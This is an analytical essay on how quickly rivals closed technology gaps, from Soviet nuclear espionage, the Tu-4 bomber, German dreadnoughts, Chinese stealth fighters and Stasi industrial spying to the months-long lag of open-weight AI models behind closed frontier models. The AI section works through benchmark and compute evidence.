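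The time the Americans took to get from their first reactor to a bomb predicted the Soviet interval very well, although Steury says that American experience did not provide a valid timetable for the Soviet programme. In June 1947 the analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had at best just reached the stage the United States had reached in December 1942, with a small experimental reactor. They added the 31 months that the Americans had then needed and got January 1950. Kurchatov's reactor had actually started in December 1946, and both the reactor and the bomb came about five months earlier than these dates. But the analysts treated January 1950 as the worst case and expected the real date to be much later.

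The CIA also believed that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project, and still said so in July 1950, months after Fuchs had confessed. That belief does not fully explain why its most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, mid-1953, was almost four years too late. If spying saved the Soviet Union one to three years, the forecast would still have been one to three years too late without the spying.

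These errors mattered because the government had planned around them. According to the foreword to Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, the original American policy of containing the Soviet Union assumed that a usable Soviet bomb was about a decade away.

### The hydrogen bomb and the wrong secret

An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms, and a hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light ones, which can make it hundreds of times as powerful. Soviet spies reported on American hydrogen bomb research from 1945. On 13 March 1948 Fuchs, by then back in Britain, gave his Soviet contact a detailed account of the "classical Super", the design that the physicist Edward Teller favoured. Translations reached Stalin within six weeks, according to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996).

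The design did not work. It consisted of a long cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, with an atomic bomb at one end to ignite it. American calculations in 1950 showed that igniting it would take enormous quantities of tritium, an even heavier and very expensive form of hydrogen. They also showed that the deuterium would probably lose heat faster than it produced it, so the reaction would die out. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, wrote in a secret 1952 history of the project that if the Russians had started from Fuchs's information, "it must have led to the same failure". Hirsch and Mathews (1990) obtained a partly declassified copy of this history for *The H-Bomb*.

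Russian records largely support this. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), reports that Soviet scientists worked in vain on their version of the cylinder until early 1954, although the Americans had lost faith in theirs in 1950. Spying may not explain all of the wasted effort, because Zeldovich was already studying a deuterium cylinder in 1945 and might have pursued it anyway. But seeing their own idea in American documents must have encouraged the Soviet scientists to keep going.

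In June 1948, meanwhile, the Soviet government created a second group under the physicist Igor Tamm to check the calculations of Zeldovich's group. Unlike Zeldovich, Tamm's group could not see the stolen documents, which made the arrangement something close to an experiment on what spying contributed. Within about four months Andrei Sakharov, a young member of Tamm's group, had thought of a different design with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. Teller had already thought of something similar, but there is no sign that Sakharov knew of it. The Soviet Union tested this "layer cake" in August 1953. It exploded with a force of 400 kilotons, about twenty times that of the first Soviet atomic bomb.

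The group without the secrets came up with the first design that worked. Sakharov had less reason than Zeldovich to assume that the Americans were on the right track, but he was an exceptional physicist, and his one success does not show that working without the secrets helps.

Tamm's group had to guess how readily deuterium and tritium fuse, although the stolen 1948 documents included measurements. In March 1949 Khariton asked for permission to share them with the group. Officials objected to showing intelligence material to "extra" people, but agreed to send the numbers without saying where they came from. The numbers arrived on 27 April, more than a year after Fuchs had handed them over and twelve days after an American journal had published similar ones. Soviet secrecy had therefore cancelled the advantage of getting them early. The numbers showed that the reaction was many tens of times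 more likely than the group had assumed, which made the layer cake look much more promising.

Fuchs passed on one idea that did turn out to be vital. The 1948 documents described using radiation from an atomic bomb to compress a small amount of fuel. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam made this the basis of a two-stage design, in which an atomic bomb compresses a separate store of fusion fuel. The first full test of the design, on 1 November 1952, released 10 megatons, 25 times the energy of the layer cake. Soviet scientists did not see how important the idea was until 1954. The Americans had not seen it either when Fuchs learned of the idea, so he could not have told Moscow which part of the documents mattered.

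The Soviet Union tested a two-stage bomb in November 1955. Hirsch and Mathews suspected that it had learned the principle from the radioactive debris of the American test in 1952, which the wind carried around the world. Bethe told them that a competent team would have needed about three years to analyse the debris and build a bomb. They also found that British scientists had learned the key to the design from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test.

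Documents released later make the theory unlikely for the Soviet Union. A memo written after Stalin's death in March 1953 shows that Soviet officials were not even sure the American test had been thermonuclear. They did collect debris from the American tests of 1954, but Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that they did not work out the design from it. When Kurchatov, Khariton and others asked permission for the 1955 test, they wrote that the Americans had probably found the same principle. They inferred this from the size of the American explosions, which secrecy about the design could not have hidden.

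Soviet leaders also learned of American decisions from the newspapers. Soviet physicists recommended a hydrogen bomb programme in the summer of 1949, but Beria set the proposal aside. After President Truman announced the American programme on 31 January 1950, Beria immediately asked for draft orders, and Stalin signed them before the end of February.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, using a design its spies had obtained. It tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb three years after the United States, although its spies had supplied only a design that failed and one good idea whose value nobody recognised. By then it had reactors, uranium mines and thousands of trained people, most of which it had lacked in 1945.

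## Why copying and spying closed some technology gaps and not others

The Soviet atomic bomb's four-year lag was ordinary for a major weapon in the twentieth century. The table compares it with six other cases in which one great power followed another. Each lag is the time between the first power reaching a milestone and the second reaching the same one.

| Technology and milestone | First | Rival | Capability lag | Rival's main route |
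|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship (HMS *Dreadnought*), in service | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 2 years 10 months | Own design |
| Long-range bomber (B-29), first flight | United States, September 1942 | Soviet Union, May 1947 | 4 years 8 months | Copying captured aircraft |
| Atomic bomb, first test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month | Stolen design, own materials |
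| Two-stage hydrogen bomb, first full test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years | Mostly own research |
| Intercontinental missile, first full-range flight | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 1 year 3 months | Own research, already under way |
| Missile with separately aimed warheads, first flight | United States, August 1968 | Soviet Union, August 1973 | 5 years | Mostly own development |
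| Advanced stealth fighter, in service | United States, December 2005 | China, September 2017 | 11 years 9 months | Own design, with stolen data and foreign engines |

The rivals that stole the most did not catch up the fastest. China took by far the longest, despite stealing a huge amount of American data, while the United States matched the Soviet missile in 15 months without a Soviet design. Stealing may still have helped. States spy hardest where they are furthest behind, so heavy spying and long delays would go together even if every stolen file shortened the delay.

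Some of these figures also depend heavily on the choice of milestone. If the milestone is entry into service, the United States was slightly ahead of the Soviet Union in intercontinental missiles. Germany's first response to *Dreadnought* lacked the turbine engines that made the British ship fast, and German battleships with turbines did not join the fleet until 1912. Counting from the F-117, an earlier American stealth aircraft that entered service in 1983, would put China 34 years behind. The table is precise enough to distinguish a lag of one year from a lag of ten, but not a lag of three years from a lag of four.

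### The Tu-4, a bomber copied from captured aircraft

The B-29 was the most advanced American bomber of the Second World War, and the United States twice refused to supply it to the Soviet Union, according to MiGFlug's *Tupolev Tu-4*. Between July and November 1944, battle damage or equipment failure forced three B-29s to land at Vladivostok, and Soviet searchers recovered a fourth that had crashed. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, the bombers' target. It held the crews for months and kept the aircraft, according to The National Interest's *One of America's Most Dangerous Bombers Also Flew for Russia and China*. Washington let the matter drop because it wanted good relations with Moscow. Smithsonian Magazine's *Made in the USSR* adds that the War Department asked the returning airmen not to talk about their stay.

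Andrei Tupolev, a leading Soviet aircraft designer, was already working on a bomber comparable to the B-29, but it was late and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. In June 1945 Stalin ordered him to copy the B-29. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber*, Tupolev's staff were told to take a B-29 apart in the reverse of Boeing's assembly order, then assign the parts to suitable factories to reproduce.

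Thousands of people at some 900 factories and institutes worked on the copy at least 12 hours a day, with no days off, and risked exile to Siberia if they failed. According to researchers cited by CBS News, the workers measured and photographed about 105,000 parts and made 40,000 detailed drawings.

Measuring a part reveals its shape, but the factory still has to find the right material and learn to work it. American aluminium sheet, for instance, came in thicknesses based on the inch, which Soviet mills did not make, so Soviet engineers had to use metric sheet that was slightly too thick or too thin. Even so, their copy of the American bomber weighed only about 1% more than the original.

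The Soviet copy of the B-29, called the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947. According to Warfare History Network, when three of the bombers flew over a Moscow air show that August, Western observers assumed they were the three captured B-29s until a fourth appeared.

The lag divides neatly into waiting and copying:

33 months from the B-29's first flight to Stalin's order + 23 months of copying = 56 months

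Boeing took about 25 months to get from the order for prototypes in August 1940 to the first flight. The Soviet Union was only two months quicker, even with a complete, working aircraft to take apart. But the captured bombers helped more than this comparison suggests, because Soviet industry was weaker than American industry and Tupolev's own design was in trouble. Without the captured aircraft, the Soviet Union would probably have waited longer for a worse bomber.

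Copying also tied the Soviet Union to a design that was going out of date. The United States first flew the B-47 jet bomber in December 1947, seven months after the Tu-4's first flight. The Tu-4 did not enter large-scale service until 1949.

### Whether complexity has made weapons harder to copy

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that nobody could copy a modern fighter the way Tupolev copied the B-29, and that Gerschenkron's "advantage of backwardness" has shrunk greatly since the early twentieth century.

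In their account, copying is quicker than inventing only under two conditions. The imitator must have what they call *absorptive capacity*, meaning the laboratories, factories and trained staff to use foreign know-how. It must also get the know-how before it goes out of date. They argue that growing complexity has made both conditions harder to meet.

By one count, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. These figures must depend heavily on what counts as a component, since Soviet engineers measured about 105,000 parts on a bomber designed in the early 1940s. The growth in software is harder to dispute. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 stealth fighter had 1.7 million and the newer F-35 has 5.6 million.

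The more parts a machine has, the more ways they can interfere with one another, and small errors matter more than they used to. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Ordinary factories do not work to such standards. In the First World War, by contrast, the carmaker Rolls-Royce was delivering reliable aircraft engines within a year of starting to make them.

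A stolen secret can be useless without the equipment to apply it. The Walker spy ring, which sold American naval secrets to Moscow, supplied information on how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines could not cut metal accurately enough to use it. The Soviet Union solved this problem by buying more accurate machines, which a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba sold it illegally in the early 1980s. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, although some had been getting quieter before the machines arrived.

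Gilli and Gilli also argue that the knowledge is now spread over too many people for one defector to pass it all on. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. Bicron, by comparison, needed only a few of Harshaw's former employees to grow its crystal.

### What hackers cannot take

Much of this argument depends on tacit knowledge, which MacKenzie and Spinardi studied in their research on nuclear weapons. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes their definition of the opposite, explicit knowledge, as information that people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy in documents or computer files. By that definition, a hacker can steal only explicit knowledge.

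MacKenzie and Spinardi write in The Independent that the Manhattan Project's physicists at first expected designing the bomb to be the easy part. The future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the work there would be too simple. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering that the physicists had underestimated.

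This shows that the work was hard, but not that the knowledge was tacit, since several thousand people could in principle have written down everything they learned. Gilli and Gilli describe stronger evidence from a later American attempt to reproduce a material that the United States had made in the 1980s for its own warheads. It had kept few records, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. Success took ten years and more than $90 million, even though no rival was hiding anything and the country had one of the most experienced weapons industries in the world. Better records might have helped, so we can't tell from this case how much of the lost knowledge was impossible to write down. But it fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's prediction that returning to an abandoned weapons technology would partly mean reinventing it.

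### Dreadnoughts and stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli test their theory by comparing Germany's response to *Dreadnought* with China's response to the F-22. *Dreadnought* had the firepower of two or three older battleships and made every existing fleet obsolete, including Britain's own.

Gilli and Gilli judge that Germany matched the British ships within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3% of German shells hit their targets, against 2.45% of British ones. Germany had seemed badly placed to respond. It had only a little over a decade of experience building modern warships, and its naval leadership obstructed turbine research to save money. German shipyards knew of the all-big-gun idea from 1903 but kept drawing older designs until late 1905.

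China had far more help. Hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of stealth fighters. China also obtained the wreckage of an F-117 that crashed in Serbia in 1999 and recruited engineers who had worked for Western companies. CSIS's *Powering Proliferation* traces China's access to foreign jet engines to British sales in the 1970s, followed by Russian assistance after the Soviet collapse.

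China began work on its stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s and put it into service in 2017. This took about 20 years, roughly as long as the United States spent on the F-22. By contrast, imitators of the industrial products Mansfield studied took 70% as long as the innovators on average. In 2019, Gilli and Gilli still rated the J-20 well below the F-22. The J-20's small forward wings made it easier to detect, its engines lacked power and its flight software had problems.

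They also argue that copying saved China little money. They put the J-20's unit cost at $100–120 million, compared with $143 million for the F-22, and call this a saving of 14 to 20%. At those prices the saving is 16 to 30%, which is still modest for a less capable aircraft.

Some of China's longer lag may come from starting further behind than Germany rather than from the difficulty of stealth. Germany in 1906 had some of the world's best steel and chemical firms, and it used Krupp's armour plate and its own advanced explosives in its battleships. China in the 1990s had little experience of making combat aircraft beyond Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s.

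Japan is a better test, because it was a leader in high technology and had built weapons with the United States for decades. Yet its F-2 fighter, based on the American F-16, was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much. Evidently a stronger rival can have trouble too, although the F-2 is only one example, and a small production run can also make an aircraft expensive.

Gilli and Gilli's other hard case, the F-22, is weaker. An American study in 2017 found that restarting production of the aircraft, six years after it had ended, would cost $10 billion. Gilli and Gilli treat this as a sign that even the inventor would struggle to copy its own aircraft. But reopening factories and rehiring suppliers would be expensive even if nobody had forgotten anything.

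### The replies, and a new engine

In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), Gilli and Gilli argued that second place in stealth may be worth little, because a tiny flaw can let an enemy's radar find the aircraft. They were answering the political scientist Robert Farley, who had objected that China might be behind the United States in stealth but was ahead of everyone else. They also pointed out that much about stealth was already public. A Soviet physicist had published the theory of reducing radar reflections in 1962, and American engineering professors had been writing about the subject since the 1980s.

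Farley's point matters more for forecasting leaks than this answer suggests. A fighter that is too visible to beat an F-22 may still beat every other aircraft in its region. China's lead over other countries is evidence that it had learned a good deal, which matters when estimating how long the United States could keep useful stealth technology to itself. Gilli and Gilli's stricter standard is the right one for estimating how long American pilots kept an advantage over Chinese ones.

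Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, had earlier warned that closer ties between military and commercial technology could let armed forces quickly reverse engineer each other's systems. He and Shahryar Pasandideh debated the issue with Gilli and Gilli in *Correspondence* (2019).

In 2019 Gilli and Gilli cited an anonymous source who saw no fundamental solution to the problems with China's new fighter engine, the WS-15. 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines* reports that the J-20 is now entering service with that engine, in 2026. On paper the WS-15 is more powerful than the F-22's engine, though China has yet to prove its reliability. Gilli and Gilli never claimed that China was bound to fail, and the engine's arrival some 20 years after the F-22 entered service fits their claim that copying is slow. But it is evidence against the barrier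 being permanent.

China may need to copy more than hardware. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) reports on a US Air Force analysis of how China understands American stealth. According to the analysis, China credits stealth's success to advanced technology, when the key was using stealth as one part of a wider air campaign. The US Air Force has an obvious interest in believing that its own skill is the hard part. Still, an air force could have the blueprints of an aircraft and not know how best to fight with it.

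### What East Germany gained from industrial spying

Case studies cannot show how much spying helps on average. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates this for East Germany, whose security ministry, the Stasi, ran a large network of informants in the West. A database of what they sent back survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck.

In an earlier draft of the paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) describe 189,725 items on science and technology that the Stasi received between 1968 and 1989. The Stasi recorded the date of each item, the source's code name and keywords for the contents. Glitz and Meyersson identify 2,968 informants. Half of them supplied no more than four items each, while the most productive, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, supplied 5,344.

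Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign items to 16 industries. They then tested whether the gap between East and West Germany in *total factor productivity*, roughly how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment, narrowed more in industries that had recently received more stolen information. They allowed for how far behind each industry was at the start and for its own research, approximated by patent counts.

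The Stasi might have sent its spies after technology for industries that the government was about to favour anyway, and those industries would then have improved even if the spies had found nothing. Glitz and Meyersson therefore ran the analysis using only information from people who were already informants at the start of the period, before the government made its later plans. They also looked at what happened when particular informants suddenly stopped reporting. In the draft, both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the simple comparison.

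The researchers also tested whether East German spying predicted changes in the gap between West Germany and other developed economies. It did not, so the result probably doesn't come from an unrelated slowdown in the West German industries that the Stasi targeted. The productivity figures are less reliable, because researchers had to reconstruct them from the records of a planned economy with artificial prices.

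Spying raised East Germany's productivity, but most of the gap with West Germany remained. The published paper estimates that without spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if East Germany had been one-third as productive as the West, it would have been about 29% as productive without its spies.

Spying left some gaps open partly because most of the stolen material was of little use. A relatively small number of high-quality items produced most of the gain. Industries already close to West German standards benefited most, so those furthest behind were the least able to use what the spies brought them.

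Stealing also displaced research. The draft found that East German industries tended to innovate less on their own when they received more stolen information. This may have made sense in the short run, since copying a known solution is cheaper than looking for a new one. But West Germany kept improving, so an industry that had let its own research shrink would need new secrets every year just to keep the gap from widening.

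A Western embargo kept advanced equipment out of Communist countries, and stolen documents could not replace all of it. The documents also could not change how a planned economy chose its managers or set its prices.

The draft gives an example from computing, the Stasi's main target. In November 1986, the head of the state-owned firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip, for delivery in 1987. The Stasi received information on manufacturing such circuits in May 1988 and the technology for the chip that September. The firm had its own Stasi branch office, yet the order took 18 to 22 months and, according to the records, was only partly fulfilled. By then, Japanese companies were making these chips in large numbers.

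The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the Stasi's scientific spying a failure because secrecy clashed with the openness that research needs. Glitz and Meyersson call it a success. They use different standards. The spying left East Germany better off than it would otherwise have been, but it did not produce an industry that could compete without spying. In electronics, according to the draft, the gap with West Germany was 416% in 1989 and would have been 562% without the spying.

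### Which cases the table leaves out

The table includes only rivals that succeeded, which makes the lags look shorter than they usually are. Sirrs's *Chasing the Chimera of the Indigenous Jet Fighter* draws on the cases of Argentina, Egypt and India, which all tried to build their own jet fighters during the Cold War. Experienced German designers helped them, including Kurt Tank, who worked for Argentina and then India. Argentina and Egypt never put their fighters into regular service. India did, but it could not get an engine powerful enough for the speed it had planned. All three countries hired people with tacit knowledge, as Bicron did, but that was not enough without an engine industry.

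The table also has no row for the B-2 stealth bomber, because in 2019, thirty years after its first flight, no other country had a comparable aircraft in service. A complete record would list that lag as "more than 30 years".

Some countries did not try to copy. Many rich states never started their own stealth fighter programme, so their absence from the table is not evidence of how hard they would have found it. Germany could also have responded to *Dreadnought* sooner if its navy had acted on what it knew in 1903.

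Famous technology races are easier to find than obscure ones. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, a thesis from a US Air Force staff school, uses early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth to examine how long technological leads last. All three changed warfare, so rivals had unusually strong reasons to catch up. CSET's *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* describes how F-117s flew through Iraq's radar defences in the Gulf War without a loss. After such a demonstration, a rival will spend far more on copying the technology than it would on copying a minor improvement, such as a slightly better truck.

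Some of the lags reflect independent work rather than leaks. American engineers were working on their intercontinental missile years before the Soviet one flew, and they would have finished at about the same time even if Soviet security had been perfect. The rival relied heavily on a captured or stolen design in only three of the seven rows, and those lags run from about four years to about twelve. Three cases are too few to give a typical figure.

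### What makes copying fast

The best predictor of how fast a rival copies a secret seems to be how much of the necessary industry it already has when it gets the secret. Germany had Krupp's armour, while the Soviet Union in 1945 had no adequate supply of uranium and China in the 1990s had no good jet engine. The East German study is the strongest evidence because it compares many industries under the same government and spy service, and it finds that those nearest to the Western standard gained the most.

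Rivals also copy faster when a rough copy will do. The Tu-4 could drop bombs despite being slightly overweight, but a stealth fighter with a few badly fitted screws loses much of its stealth. Stolen drawings are therefore less useful to a country that cannot yet manufacture to the standard they require.

A secret is easier to copy when it is concentrated in one object or a few people. A complete aircraft, or a handful of people who know how to grow a crystal, can give a rival most of what it needs. Fifty terabytes of files may contain far more information but still omit what thousands of engineers learned by testing. Having many secrets can even be a burden, because someone has to work out which few are valuable.

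How badly the rival wants the result also matters. Stalin could put 900 factories and institutes to work on the Tu-4 bomber, an effort few firms or governments could match. The Tu-4 is therefore a better guide to how fast a state can copy when it spares no expense than to how fast most rivals will.

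## How quickly rivals match the leading AI models

Rivals now match the leading AI models within months, sooner than in any of the seven weapons cases. The comparison is a little unfair, because a new AI model usually improves on the last one, while the first stealth aircraft were something new. The companies chasing the AI leaders are also better placed than the Soviet Union was in 1945. They already have data centres, experienced researchers and a recent model of their own, so they can use a new idea as soon as they have it.

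Most measurements compare *closed* models, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls, with *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, so the gap between the two kinds is also a rough guide to how far China is behind the United States.

### How researchers measure the gap

The latest general estimate is that the best open-weight model is about three months behind the leading closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days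 behind.

These figures change daily. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day each day after that because no better open-weight model appeared. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Moonshot had already released the model in October without its weights. The company itself was therefore less than 64 days behind.

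Such trends are hard to extrapolate. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* measured the gap in much the same way and forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on that date, but Raschka found a three-month lag for the same day.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry measured it in October 2026 for the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's index of cyber ability, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By October, the leading closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

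Measuring the gap in months avoids a problem with measuring it in percentage points. Suppose the leader answers 99% of questions correctly and its rival 98%. The gap is one point, but the rival makes twice as many mistakes. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, calculate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. They also prove that on any test with a maximum score the gap in points eventually closes, even if the leader outspends its rival by more every year. The lag in months is the same whether researchers count correct answers or mistakes, because the date when the leader first reached the rival's level doesn't change. The lag becomes uninformative only when both models are close to a perfect score.

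Several other groups have published estimates of the lag in months. Epoch AI has an index of general ability as well as its cyber index, and its *Open-weight models* lists a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers hacking skills. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones.

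| Measurement | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
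| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, private questions | 8 to 10 months |

Some of the variation comes from statistical choices. Epoch AI recalculated its general index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as matching a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. If Epoch had required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag would have been six months instead of four.

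The choice of test matters as much, since the lag is roughly twice as long on private questions as on public ones. Developers can tune a model towards questions they have seen, and Epoch suspects that the makers of open-weight models do more of this, which would explain the difference.

The lag also depends on which skill is measured. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about as good at attacking simulated company networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. When its weights came out, Kimi was four or five months behind by that measure, but two months behind on Raschka's general index.

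It isn't clear whether the gap is shrinking. In cybersecurity, AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026, and in December it found that the gap had "broadly held". Epoch's average gap for general ability rose slightly, from three months between 2023 and late 2025 to four months in early 2026. In an earlier case, according to SemiAnalysis, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

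A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so if open models lag by 4.4 months, closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, "still significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. AISI put the same model only four to seven months behind. The two findings are compatible because closed models had made some of their largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026.

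### Why the public gap is not the true gap

All these figures are capability lags, so they don't show when a rival learned how the leader built its model. Moonshot might have learned of one of Anthropic's techniques on the day Anthropic first used it, and then needed three months to train a model with it. Or it might have developed a different technique and never learned Anthropic's.

The figures also date each model from its release, which can be long after the developer first had it working. The lag between the working models is:

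true lag = public lag + time the leader held its model back − time the rival held its model back

The true gap between a leading AI model and a rival's match is longer than the gap between their public releases whenever the leader waits longer to release. If the rival releases its model three months after the leader, but the leader tested its model privately for five months and the rival for one, the true gap is seven months. Leaders seem likely to wait longer, because a company that is behind has more to gain from releasing its best model quickly. According to Epoch, the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

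Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is an example. Anthropic announced it in spring 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong hacking abilities about five months after the announcement. A count of only publicly sold models, such as Raschka's, would leave out Mythos Preview. Even the five-month figure omits the time the model existed before Anthropic announced it.

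A lead over open-weight models is also different from a lead over the nearest competitor. In October 2026, the leading American companies were several months ahead of China but had almost no lead over one another. According to Mantell and Stewart, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on Epoch's general index that month with 169 points, and Google's newest model had 166. Earlier in the year, a gap of eight points had corresponded to about four months, so Google's three-point gap would be roughly six weeks.

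### Compute and "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of private know-how from the effect of computing power. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they compared the compute used in training with the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

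log-odds of a correct answer = effect of compute + effect of release period + effect of developer + remainder

The log-odds is the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. The release period captures progress from techniques that improved everyone's models. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", is how much better a company's models do than other models from the same period with the same compute. The remainder is whatever was specific to one model.

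Each effect can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute. Using ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.789, and coming from the last period instead of the first raised them by 0.692. Shared progress was therefore worth:

10^(0.692 ÷ 0.789) ≈ 7.5 times the compute

| Comparison | Factor |
|---|---|
| Compute of the best late model against the best early one | About 5,000 |
| Shared progress over the period | 7.5 |
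| Most efficient developer against small developers | Up to 61 |
| Efficient against inefficient models from the same developer (90th against 10th percentile) | 41 |

For the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute. Know-how mattered more for smaller models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, and private techniques contributed about as much to this as shared ones.

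The 61-fold figure compares the most efficient developers with small ones, so it doesn't measure the leading companies' advantage over their rivals. Microsoft, with a factor of about 60, is known for its small models. DeepSeek's factor was 2.3. OpenAI's was about 10, but the margin of error is so wide that its true advantage over small developers could be zero. Closed developers rarely disclose how much compute they use, so the researchers had to rely on outside estimates, which makes the study least informative about the companies whose secrets matter most.

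The 5,000-fold growth in compute probably overstates how fast the frontier moved, because it is measured from Meta's Llama 2, although OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations in training, about 26 times as many as Llama 2. Measured from GPT-4, compute grew about 190-fold. This is still far more than the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress, so the main conclusion holds.

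Mertens and colleagues' "secret sauce" is not all secret. It includes good engineering, high-quality data and the use of stronger models as teachers. A rival could learn every method and still lack the engineers. The "secret sauce" will also leave out some real secrets. A private technique that a company used in only one model would count towards the remainder, and one that leaked quickly would count as shared progress.

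It would also be wrong to conclude that secrets account for only 10 or 20% of a lead. Compute can explain most of a model's performance and still explain little of the difference between two companies that both have a lot of it. Shared progress of 7.5-fold over about 20 months is roughly 3.5-fold a year. Suppose two companies have equal compute, but one has private techniques that make it twice as efficient. Waiting for shared progress to make up the difference would take the other:

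12 × log 2 ÷ log 3.5 ≈ 6.6 months

If it also doubled its compute every year, it would need a little over four months. A twofold advantage from secrets, though small next to the other factors in the table, could therefore explain the whole public gap. So could the American companies' greater supply of chips. The study makes it unlikely that secrets are the main reason the best models keep improving, but it can't show how much of a three-month lead comes from them.

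Followers also seem to need much less compute than leaders. Epoch estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, used about a tenth as much training compute as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, though Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. Their scores on Epoch's general index were close, at 148 and 150. Moonshot could have saved that compute by reading published research, making its own discoveries or learning from other companies' models.

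### How followers catch up

The simplest way for rivals to catch up is to use models that others have published. Most of the models that Mertens and colleagues studied were not built from scratch; 770 entries on the main public ranking of open-weight models were versions of 211 base models. But developers of "open" models keep secrets too. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none fully described the training data. A rival can use or adapt such a model without learning how to build its successor.

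Independent discovery is hard to observe, but it must be common, because the leading developers work on the same problems and draw on much the same public research. Competitors also learn from a launch that something is possible, as the Soviet government did from Hiroshima. Google's October model brought it closer to the frontier than it had been since February. Google designs its own AI chips and employs many researchers, so it could plausibly have caught up without using rivals' secrets.

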